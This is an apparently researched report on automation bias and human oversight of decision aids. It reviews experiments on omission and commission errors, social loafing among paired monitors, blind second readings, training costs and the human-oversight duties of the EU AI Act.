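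The 48 pairs and the 48 students who worked alone did not differ significantly in either omission or commission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded in 2000 that they were equally likely to make both. The experiment was large enough to rule out the full gain expected if partners missed events independently. Given the overall average of 1.85 missed events, independence would have meant about 2.6 for single students and 1.1 for pairs. The published standard deviation implies a margin of error of about 0.7 events for the difference between the groups, so a gap of 1.5 would very likely have shown up, but a gain of half an event might not have.

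The co-pilots were also limited as checkers because the multiplication took some of their attention and they could prevent a commission error only by speaking up before the pilot pressed the button.

The evidence is weaker for airline pilots, who might do better than students because they train to work as a crew. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites a 2001 study of professional aircrews by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell as finding no clear benefit from a second crew member. According to Skitka's report, the pilot simulation that ran alongside the student experiment included only two-person crews, so it could show that crews still made these errors but not whether a pilot alone would have made more.

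Instruction did not help the pilots either, although an explanation of automation bias had reduced the students' commission errors. The pilots may have believed they were already checking. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false message, although they said such a message alone did not justify doing so. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions tended to remember signs of trouble that they would have expected but that had not been there. Pilots who remember checking will probably think a briefing about failing to check doesn't apply to them.

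Habit may matter too, since the students had first used their aid that day, whereas the pilots had received accurate messages for years. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The study may also have missed a modest effect of the instruction, because each crew of two pilots counts as only one observation.

### When each partner does less

People often put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka's report cites research from 1989 in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did when working alone. But Skitka's own experiment counted errors, not how often the partners checked, so it can't show whether they loafed.

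In 2007, Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey measured how much people checked an automated system. People who believed a partner was also checking it checked less than people who worked alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found the same with 46 people. Neither experiment could show whether two partners who each check less still check more together than one person does alone, because the people who worked alone checked almost everything.

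Cymek and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment to answer that question. Thirty-six people, nearly all of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and supervised software that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, they had to open two readings. Some worked alone, while others had a partner at the next desk who supervised the same software. A partition separated the partners, and they could not talk. The experimenters told the pairs that only their team result would count.

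| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| One member of a pair | 85 (59%) |
| Both members of a pair combined | 125 (87%) |
| Two people combined, if each checked as much as a person alone and their omissions were unrelated (calculated) | 137 (95%) |

Having a partner reduced a person's checking by about a quarter. Together, the pair did not check significantly more than one person working alone, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second checker.

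The second person may still have helped. Pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for a person working alone. Based on the published test statistics, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 fewer checks by the pair to 31 more. The true range is probably wider, because the analysis seems to have counted each pair's score twice. Although the experiment is good evidence of loafing, it is only weak evidence that the second person added nothing.

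The pairs' advantage shrank during the session. People who worked alone checked slightly more as time went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less. Most of the advantage came in the first eight minutes, and a real shift lasts much longer.

The software made no errors in that experiment, so the experiment could not test whether pairs missed more failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which failures did occur. People who worked with a partner and did not expect individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the pair's combined performance was no better than one person's.

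Loafing on this scale does not necessarily remove the whole benefit. If a person alone finds a share *d* of the failures, each partner finds 0.75*d*. Provided their misses are unrelated, the pair then finds

1 − (1 − 0.75*d*)²

This is larger than *d* whenever *d* is below 0.89. So either people working alone found around nine in ten failures, which left little room for improvement, or partners tended to miss the same failures.

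People may not notice that they are loafing. In the 2016 experiment, people with a partner knew that they weren't solely responsible for the software, but they reported about as much motivation as people who worked alone. If a manager asks two colleagues whether they still check carefully, they may sincerely say yes and be wrong.

Adding more people could make a crew less reliable. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which social loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15% with every person added. On that assumption, crews of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger crews eventually become less reliable.

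### When both miss the same thing

Two people who each do their full share can still miss the same events, because some events are harder to notice than others. Suppose each person misses 2% of the easy events and 60% of the hard ones, and half of the events are hard. Each person then misses 31% overall, as in the student experiment. If the two people never influence each other, they will both miss 0.04% of the easy events and 36% of the hard ones. That is 18% of all events, almost twice the 10% or so found by multiplying their average miss rates.

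Engineers have the same problem with backup software. *Reasoning about the Reliability* reports that, in experiments, separately written programs did not fail independently. If two such programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers therefore cannot assume that both will fail together only once in a million.

People who share a workplace can also end up looking in the same direction. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. The table shows how long each pilot looked at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, and at the main navigation display during a stretch of 375 seconds:

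| Average seconds | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude indicator, flying pilot | 213 | 48 |
| Attitude indicator, monitoring pilot | 58 | 40 |
| Navigation display, flying pilot | 18 | 52 |
| Navigation display, monitoring pilot | 36 | 50 |

When the autopilot took over, the flying pilot looked at the attitude indicator much less. The monitoring pilot also looked at it less, instead of making up for the change. For at least 287 of the 375 seconds, neither pilot was looking at it, even if they never looked at the same moment.

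Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring and suggests it may explain some accidents that investigators attribute to inadequate monitoring. In those accidents, both pilots may have been monitoring actively but looking in the same place. The simulated flights were routine and involved a lot of navigation, so they do not show how often parallel monitoring leads a crew to miss a failure. A short glance may also be enough to see that an aircraft is level.

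A second person may also look in the right place and see what they expect to see, because someone else has already dealt with it. A Flight Safety Foundation article describes a flight on which the first officer left out a step while setting up a system. The crew then went through two checklists covering the relevant panel and did not notice the wrong setting either time.

The earlier checker can also be a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) examined people who inspected parts for defects after a robot had inspected them. According to IFLScience's *Humans Turn To Social Loafing When Robots Help With Tasks*, they caught fewer defects towards the end of the task, once they had seen that the robot had flagged several. The researchers suspect that the participants were still looking at the parts but taking in less, as some of the AutoCAMS students did.

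This is a particular danger when two people approve an aid's recommendation in turn. The second person sees that a colleague has already approved the recommendation, which gives them another reason to accept it. If the colleague approved it because the aid is usually right, that approval adds no information.

### Making the checks more independent

The most direct remedy is a blind second reading, in which a second person judges the case without seeing the aid's answer or the colleague's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which a person and an AI system first judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI system's answer decides.

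Berger and colleagues calculated how this procedure would have performed on ten existing sets of data, with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It was more accurate than showing the AI system's advice to one person in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. But it was worse at catching the AI system's errors:

| After a person and the AI system disagreed | One person sees the AI advice | A second person decides independently |
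|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answer accepted | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong AI answer rejected | 80% | 47% |

The second row is less surprising given that there were only two possible answers. A person who disagrees with a wrong AI answer must already have the right one, and only has to keep it. The second person starts from scratch on a case that the AI system got wrong, and people also tended to find those cases hard.

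The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI systems were right 77% of the time. It was about 10 points more accurate than a person with advice when the systems were right, and about 12 points less accurate when they were wrong. On these averages, showing the advice to one person is the better choice if a mistake on a case the AI system got wrong does more than about three times as much harm as a mistake on a case it got right. A blind second reading, at least in this form, could therefore be the wrong choice for an employer whose main worry is the rare serious error.

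The calculation may also overstate the procedure's benefit. It used judgements from people who had worked alone, so none of them could have become less careful because a colleague would settle any disagreement. The second person had to step in on between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task, which is expensive. Accuracy rose when that person was good at the task, so an employer could reserve the role for senior staff.

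Giving two people separate information is another way to stop them from missing the same thing. For example, one pilot could watch the attitude indicator while the other follows the route. Jarvis recommends research into ways for pilots to complement each other's monitoring, but the eye-tracking study did not test any. Dividing the displays makes it more likely that someone is watching each one, but it leaves nobody to catch what that person misses.

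The best evidence is for individual feedback. In the experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, some people with a partner expected to hear afterwards how well they had done individually. They checked the software and found its failures about as well as people who worked alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals. In the 2013 experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that the same expectation reduced loafing. The feedback was due only after the task, so expecting it was enough to change what people did.

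Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect in the earlier flight simulation. The Berlin researchers told participants that one particular task would be tracked, which may be harder to overlook than a general duty to perform well. These experiments did not test the weaker step of naming one person as responsible without measuring what they do.

Written procedures usually do name someone. In *By the Book*, Bhana (2010) concluded from a survey of US airline pilots that good written guidance and procedures reduce complacency. The survey relied on pilots' accounts of their own behaviour, so it can't establish that the procedures were the cause. The pilots also reported uneven checking. Only 54% of 276 pilots said they deliberately checked the automation's mode at least 86% of the time after a late runway change or a similar event that required reprogramming.

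Observers in real cockpits also found late and missed checks. At all three airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation article, the monitoring pilot had to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. The observers recorded 137 times when pilots made this call late or not at all. Some had good reason, since climbs and descents are busy, but assigning a check to a pilot does not ensure that it gets done.

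### Training crews to question automation

Airlines already teach pilots to work together through crew resource management, which developed after a series of accidents in the 1970s. Shively, Lachter and colleagues (2018), in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, describe how this training changed. Early courses were classroom seminars on personality and leadership, which many pilots disliked and which did not reliably affect how they flew. Airlines later identified specific behaviours that instructors could observe and had crews practise them in full flight simulators.

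One of these is called "verbalize, verify, monitor". Before changing the autopilot's mode, the flying pilot says what they intend to do. The other pilot confirms that it fits the plan, and both then watch to see whether the aircraft does it. The training also teaches crews to expect errors, so that pointing one out carries less stigma.

Shively and colleagues propose extending this training to automation. Crews would treat an automated system as a teammate whose suggestions they can question, and designers would build systems that can show the reasons for a suggestion and compare options. The idea suits the problem because a co-pilot who has practised challenging a captain may be readier to challenge a computer. But the paper includes no test of whether such training reduces omission or commission errors.

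Saying an intention aloud may also make the second check less independent. A pilot who hears "The next turn is to the right" knows what answer to expect before looking at the map. Asking "Which way is the next turn?" would make the pilot find the answer for themselves. Trainers could compare the statement and the question in a simulator by entering a wrong turn in the flight computer and counting how many crews notice it with each.

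### Groups that work with AI

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, worked on new product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. The experiment measured the quality of the work, not whether people caught the AI system's errors, so it doesn't show that a company using AI can do without a second reviewer.

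Other groups use a second AI system as the extra checker. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could replace their own answer with an answer from either of two AI systems. When the two systems gave the same answer, teams switched to it more readily, and those switches were usually right. When the systems disagreed, teams more often kept a wrong answer even though one of the systems had the right one.

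Agreement was a useful signal in these quizzes, but its value depends on how often the two systems make the same mistake. Systems built from similar data may well share errors, as people with the same training do. A team that takes agreement as proof will then accept those errors, because no disagreement prompts anyone to check.

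## Deciding whether training is enough

An employer who has trained staff, and perhaps added a second checker, still has to decide whether the remaining errors are few enough. Knowing that training cut errors by a third isn't enough to decide this. If hundreds of errors a year remain, the employer probably has to change the tool as well, but if only one remains, the training may have been unnecessary.

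### From a training effect to a remaining risk

The basic calculation needs three numbers:

harmful acceptances = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that people follow

Suppose staff receive 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 20 (1 in 500) are wrong. If staff follow 64% of the wrong ones, as Skitka's students did after normal instruction, they make about 13 errors a year. If they follow 43%, as the students did after an explanation of automation bias, they still make about nine. The explanation would prevent about four errors a year, though given the uncertainty in the student experiment, it might prevent anywhere from one to seven.

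Checking also takes time. Suppose the explanation makes staff spend an average of five more seconds on each recommendation, or about 14 hours a year in total. The table shows how the result depends on the aid's error rate:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Accepted before training | Accepted after training | Extra checking time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 128 | 86 | 20 minutes |
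| 1 in 500 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 3.3 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 33 hours |

If an uncaught error takes a day's work to fix, the extra checking saves more time than it takes in the first two rows but not in the third. With the most reliable aid, the extra checking is worthwhile only if an error would do serious harm, such as injuring someone.

The employer also has to count the correct recommendations that staff reject. If training makes them reject one more of every 100 correct recommendations, that adds about 100 needless rejections a year. With an aid that is wrong once in 500 recommendations, that is 24 added needless rejections for each error prevented.

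For an aid that raises alarms, the calculation also has to include the problems it fails to report. The explanation that Skitka and colleagues tested did not reduce omission errors, in which people miss those problems. If the aid also fails to report 20 problems a year, and staff miss 31% of them as the students did, they will miss about six with or without the explanation. Total errors then fall from 19 to about 15, a reduction of 22% instead of a third.

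Employers can judge training results more easily if they set a limit beforehand. An employer who expects 20 wrong recommendations a year, and can tolerate staff following two of them, needs staff who follow no more than 10%. The students who were given the explanation were still far above that limit. Exposure to failures might be enough, since only 2 of the 44 AutoCAMS students who experienced an early failure followed the later wrong diagnosis. But with so few students, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

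### Why laboratory rates do not transfer

The student rates illustrate the calculation, but an employer should not use them as a forecast. The undergraduates in Skitka's first experiment took part to meet a course requirement and had practised the whole task for only ten minutes. If they missed a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds, so the miss had no lasting consequence. The aid also gave a wrong direction about once in 17 events, far more often than a good workplace aid would.

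Professionals have more at stake than these students but see far fewer errors, so they may follow a smaller or larger share of wrong advice.

How often people follow wrong advice also varies a great deal between experiments. The West Point cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice on aircraft, while 74% of the students in the Berlin experiment with unreported faults ordered a wrong repair. For 20 wrong recommendations, the first rate would mean fewer than two harmful acceptances and the second about 15.

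The employer therefore has to measure the rate among its own staff, and can do so with a fairly small test. Suppose 29 people each receive one wrong recommendation, without knowing which of their cases contains it, and all of them reject it. If staff really followed 10% of wrong recommendations, this would happen with a probability of only

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

so the result is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 10%. If one person follows the wrong recommendation, the employer needs 45 rejections out of 46 for similar confidence. The calculation assumes that people don't warn each other, so everyone should take the test at about the same time or receive different errors of similar difficulty.

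### What to ask about a training programme

Most buyers and auditors will see a supplier's results before they can run a test of their own. These questions help them judge whether the results are relevant:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which failures did trainees practise? | Practice with unreported faults did not help the Berlin students to catch a wrong diagnosis. |
| Who took the test? | Students and online workers may check much less, or much more, than experienced staff. |
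| When did they take it? | A test on the day of the course can't show what people will do after months of correct advice. |
| How many wrong recommendations did the test include, and did an untrained group take it too? | A few errors give a very imprecise rate, and people may improve simply because they have taken the test before. |
| Did the test count how often people rejected correct advice? | Otherwise, a course that only makes people suspicious will look successful. |
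| Did the test measure what people did, or only what they knew? | People can describe automation bias correctly and still follow wrong advice. |
| Which version of the tool did the course cover? | An update may remove some weaknesses and introduce others. |

Suppose a supplier reports that 95% of trainees passed a final quiz and that they caught twice as many errors as before. The quiz measures only knowledge. The second result is more useful, but if trainees went from catching one error in ten to two in ten, they still missed 80%. The buyer should ask for the counts behind any percentage and use the share of errors that trainees still followed in the calculation above.

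A supplier who has never tested whether trainees catch wrong advice can't estimate the remaining risk. The course may still be good, but the buyer would have to find out by testing staff before and after it, ideally with half of them taking the course later as a comparison group.

### Changing the tool or the work

Training can reduce only the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, but an employer can reduce the number of wrong recommendations by buying a more reliable aid. If the aid in the example were wrong once in 1,000 recommendations instead of once in 500, staff would meet ten errors a year. If untrained staff still followed 64% of those errors, they would make 6.4 harmful acceptances a year, compared with 8.6 for trained staff using the old aid. People may check a more reliable aid less, but it would still do more good than the training unless they followed more than 86%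 of its errors.

Lowering workload can greatly increase the share of failures people catch. In the 1993 experiments, people with nothing else to do caught nearly all the failures of software with constant reliability, but people who also had to steer and manage fuel caught only a third. None of the training described in earlier sections produced a gain of that size on the same task. But paying someone only to watch is expensive, and the experimental sessions were much shorter than a working day. Workload also matters less when the checking itself is hard.

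When an aid shows its confidence in each case, people can see where to focus their effort. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

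Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. The last result is useful because the basic calculation counts every wrong recommendation that someone follows as harmful, but a pilot who notices the error in time can still avoid the stall.

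*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes earlier results on showing people a system's uncertainty as mixed. In one study, showing people that a system was highly uncertain about its input reduced their trust in it. In another, showing a model's confidence as a percentage had little effect on reliance when people also knew the model's overall accuracy.

Much depends on whether the aid's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Suppose it marks 500 of the 10,000 recommendations as uncertain, including 14 of the 20 errors. If staff follow 20% of the marked errors and 64% of the unmarked ones, they make 2.8 + 3.8 = 6.6 harmful acceptances, fewer than after the training. If the marks are no better than random, they will include only one error on average, and staff will make 12.4 harmful acceptances. Even good marks may lead staff to trust everything unmarked. If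 staff then follow 90% of the unmarked errors, the total rises from 6.6 to 8.2.

Another option is to make people record their own judgement before they see the advice. They can then compare the two, and the employer can see how often advice leads them to abandon a right answer. But people can still follow wrong advice. The psychology students who discussed questions with a language model had answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. That experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much answering first helped. Answering first also takes time. An extra minute on each of 10,000 recommendations a year adds up to 167 hours.

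An aid can also support people's analysis without recommending an action. The first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues included a limited test of this idea, in which one version of the aid named the fault but left the repair to the operator. People with that version followed the wrong diagnosis exactly as often as people with the other two versions. The groups were small, but removing the recommended action is unlikely to help much if the aid still gives a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis largely determines the repair. Giving people evidence they can check, such as the sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, looks more promising.

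Few experiments compare training with design directly, and their results differ. Skitka and colleagues' explanation worked better than their on-screen prompt to verify. Mozannar and colleagues found no clear difference between teaching people rules about an aid's weak cases and showing the rules on screen. In the icing experiment, the display helped pilots more than knowing the overall reliability, which an instructor could teach in a briefing.

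This may be partly because the displays differed in how much information they gave about the case at hand. The prompt to verify was the same for every recommendation, while the pilots' display and the traffic-light ratings that helped AI-trained physicians changed with the situation.

None of these trials compares failure exposure training with a redesigned aid, which would be the most useful comparison for an employer choosing between them. An employer with enough staff could give some of them the training, some the redesigned aid, some both and some neither, then count how many wrong and how many correct recommendations each group rejects.

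### What European law requires

Some employers in the European Union also have a legal duty to prepare staff. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use them.

Its broadest training duty is in Article 4, which covers AI literacy and is not limited to high-risk systems. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened it from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge and experience and of how they will use the system. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches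 a particular level of literacy.

According to the amendment's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies in particular. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. A short general course may well satisfy Article 4, even if staff follow just as many wrong recommendations afterwards.

Stricter duties will apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in education, credit scoring and asylum decisions, as well as safety components of certain products. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

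1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override its output;
5. intervene in its operation or stop it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a surveillance camera, at least two competent people must also separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

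Neither article applies yet. The 2026 amendment delays them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

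Critics can object that a duty to make people aware of their bias places the burden on the user. A provider could add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, and an overseer who is tired and has too many cases would still be unable to resist the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere requirement to notify people. They also point out that the duty falls on providers, although deployers control many causes of the bias, including workload and training. Some remedies, such as giving people fewer cases, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

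But awareness is only one of the five things that overseers need under the Act, and the system as a whole must allow effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that Article 14 should require measures that actually reduce the bias, and that deployers share the duty where they control its causes. This seems the better reading, because a system that people cannot oversee effectively fails the first requirement of Article 14 even if everyone knows about automation bias. Neither article mentions workload, however, so a deployer could argue that it has done enough by training people and giving them authority to override the system.

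Naming only over-reliance could also encourage providers to design systems that lead people to reject too many correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the deployer would bear the consequences of those errors, and the people affected by the decisions could suffer too. If a system correctly recommends a benefit payment and an official overrides it out of caution, the applicant loses money they are entitled to.

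An awareness duty will be difficult to enforce. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine what information overseers received and how quickly they decided. Deployers will have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which should help. But a log would have made the AutoCAMS students who opened every reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis look careful.

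Sometimes people disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's percentage. It would then be hard to show that the overseer had relied too much on the system.

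An employer that complies with the AI Act may still breach data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a lender could therefore be making automated decisions even if its loan officers know about automation bias and have the power to disagree with the score.

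Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. The delay in preparing those standards was one reason for the 2026 amendment. They also say the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators would require anything so costly for every high-risk system. An employer can start with a much cheaper test, because the one with 29 people needs only one planted error per person.
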